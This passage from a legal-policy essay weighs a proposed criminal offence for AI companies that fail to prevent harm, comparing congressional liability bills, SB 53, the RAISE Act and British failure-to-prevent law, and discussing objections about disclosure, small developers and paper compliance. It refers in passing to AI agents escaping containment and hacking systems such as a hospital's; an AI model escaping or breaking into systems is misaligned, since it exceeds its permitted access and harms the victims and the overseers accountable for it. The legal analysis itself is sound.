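The offence would also leave gaps. It requires a company to have both developed and deployed the system, so if a business ran another company's model with the safeguards switched off, both companies might escape liability. The proposal is also unclear about chatbots. Slabe defines the first element as conduct that "caused harm" but later writes that prosecutors must prove the system "caused or materially contributed to" it. A chatbot company could still argue under the narrower wording that the gunman caused the deaths, while under the broader wording it might have to defend its safeguards whenever an attacker had received useful answers.

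### Bills in Congress

The closest bill to Slabe's proposal comes from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Hawley argued for such a law at a hearing on 30 September, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A new hacking offence that required intent would leave prosecutors no better off than they are now, but if recklessness were enough, they could rely on the warnings a company had received.

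A 2025 Senate bill would classify AI systems as products and let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people bring civil suits against developers, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That would settle whether a chatbot is a product, which Florida and OpenAI might otherwise spend years arguing about.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it would in return displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but not general state law. State attorneys general would lose the duties that are easiest to enforce but keep their consumer protection and nuisance claims. Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December 2026.

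Britain, where the failure-to-prevent model comes from, had not extended it beyond bribery, tax evasion and fraud when Slabe wrote in August.

### Objections to a new offence

#### Too much criminal law

Critics of overcriminalisation argue that legislatures respond to every alarming event with a new crime when civil law would be enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Slabe cites, would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable in tort, as the law does for people who keep wild animals. Even a careful developer would have to pay for the damage its AI caused, but it would not be convicted of a crime for it.

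Slabe replies that damages do not condemn anyone and require someone to sue, which Hugging Face is not known to have done. He adds that a criminal court can put a company on probation and supervise its reforms. These points show why private suits are not enough, but not why the remedy has to be criminal. A statute could create the same duty, let attorneys general enforce it with large civil penalties, and avoid most of the constitutional argument over the burden of proof. The public condemnation would be weaker, but that may be acceptable while nobody agrees on what adequate precautions are.

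#### Less disclosure

Much of what the public knows about escaped agents comes from the companies' own reviews, such as Anthropic's. A company's lawyers might advise against starting a review that could uncover a crime by the company. Companies also have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so prosecutors could use legally required reports against them.

A British case shows the worry is realistic. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, reported suspected bribery to the police after a new chief executive investigated it. Prosecutors still charged the firm with failing to prevent bribery, and a jury convicted it in 2018. The firm was dormant by then and received no punishment.

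A legislature could reduce the problem by rewarding companies that report early, or by barring prosecutors from using a report as evidence if it was timely and complete. The Texas act already protects some companies that discover a violation through their own testing. Mandatory reporting would also help, because a company that hid an incident would commit a separate violation. But under SB 53's current threshold, a company does not have to report an escape that injures nobody.

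#### The burden on small developers

The jury rejected Skansen's defence that a small firm working from one open-plan office did not need an elaborate policy against bribery. A start-up with ten engineers could have the same difficulty proving that its precautions were adequate, because it would have fewer records and less money for expert witnesses than OpenAI.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use revenue thresholds to limit the burden on smaller companies, and Britain's fraud offence covers only large organisations. A similar exemption would make Slabe's offence easier to pass, but a small company's agent can break into a hospital's computer systems as easily as a large company's can. It might be better to cover every developer, set the harm threshold high and judge precautions by what a company of that size could afford. A start-up would then not need a compliance department, but would still have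 to check whether its test server was connected to the internet.

#### Compliance only on paper

A company might also protect itself by writing impressive policies that its engineers ignore. The risk is greatest if the law treats a certificate as proof of care. SB 813, a bill pending in California in 2025, would have required courts to presume that a developer was not liable for harm if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified its model. The injured person would have had to rebut that presumption.

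SB 53 relies heavily on what companies write about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. It argues that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both positions depend on outsiders being able to tell whether a company follows its framework, but SB 53 does not require the outside audits that would help them do so.

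Slabe's offence is less vulnerable to paper compliance, because a court would examine the precautions after they had failed. Prosecutors could ask who read the alerts, whether anyone tested the barrier and what happened when an engineer raised a concern. A policy that nobody followed would count against the company, because it would show the company knew what it should have done.
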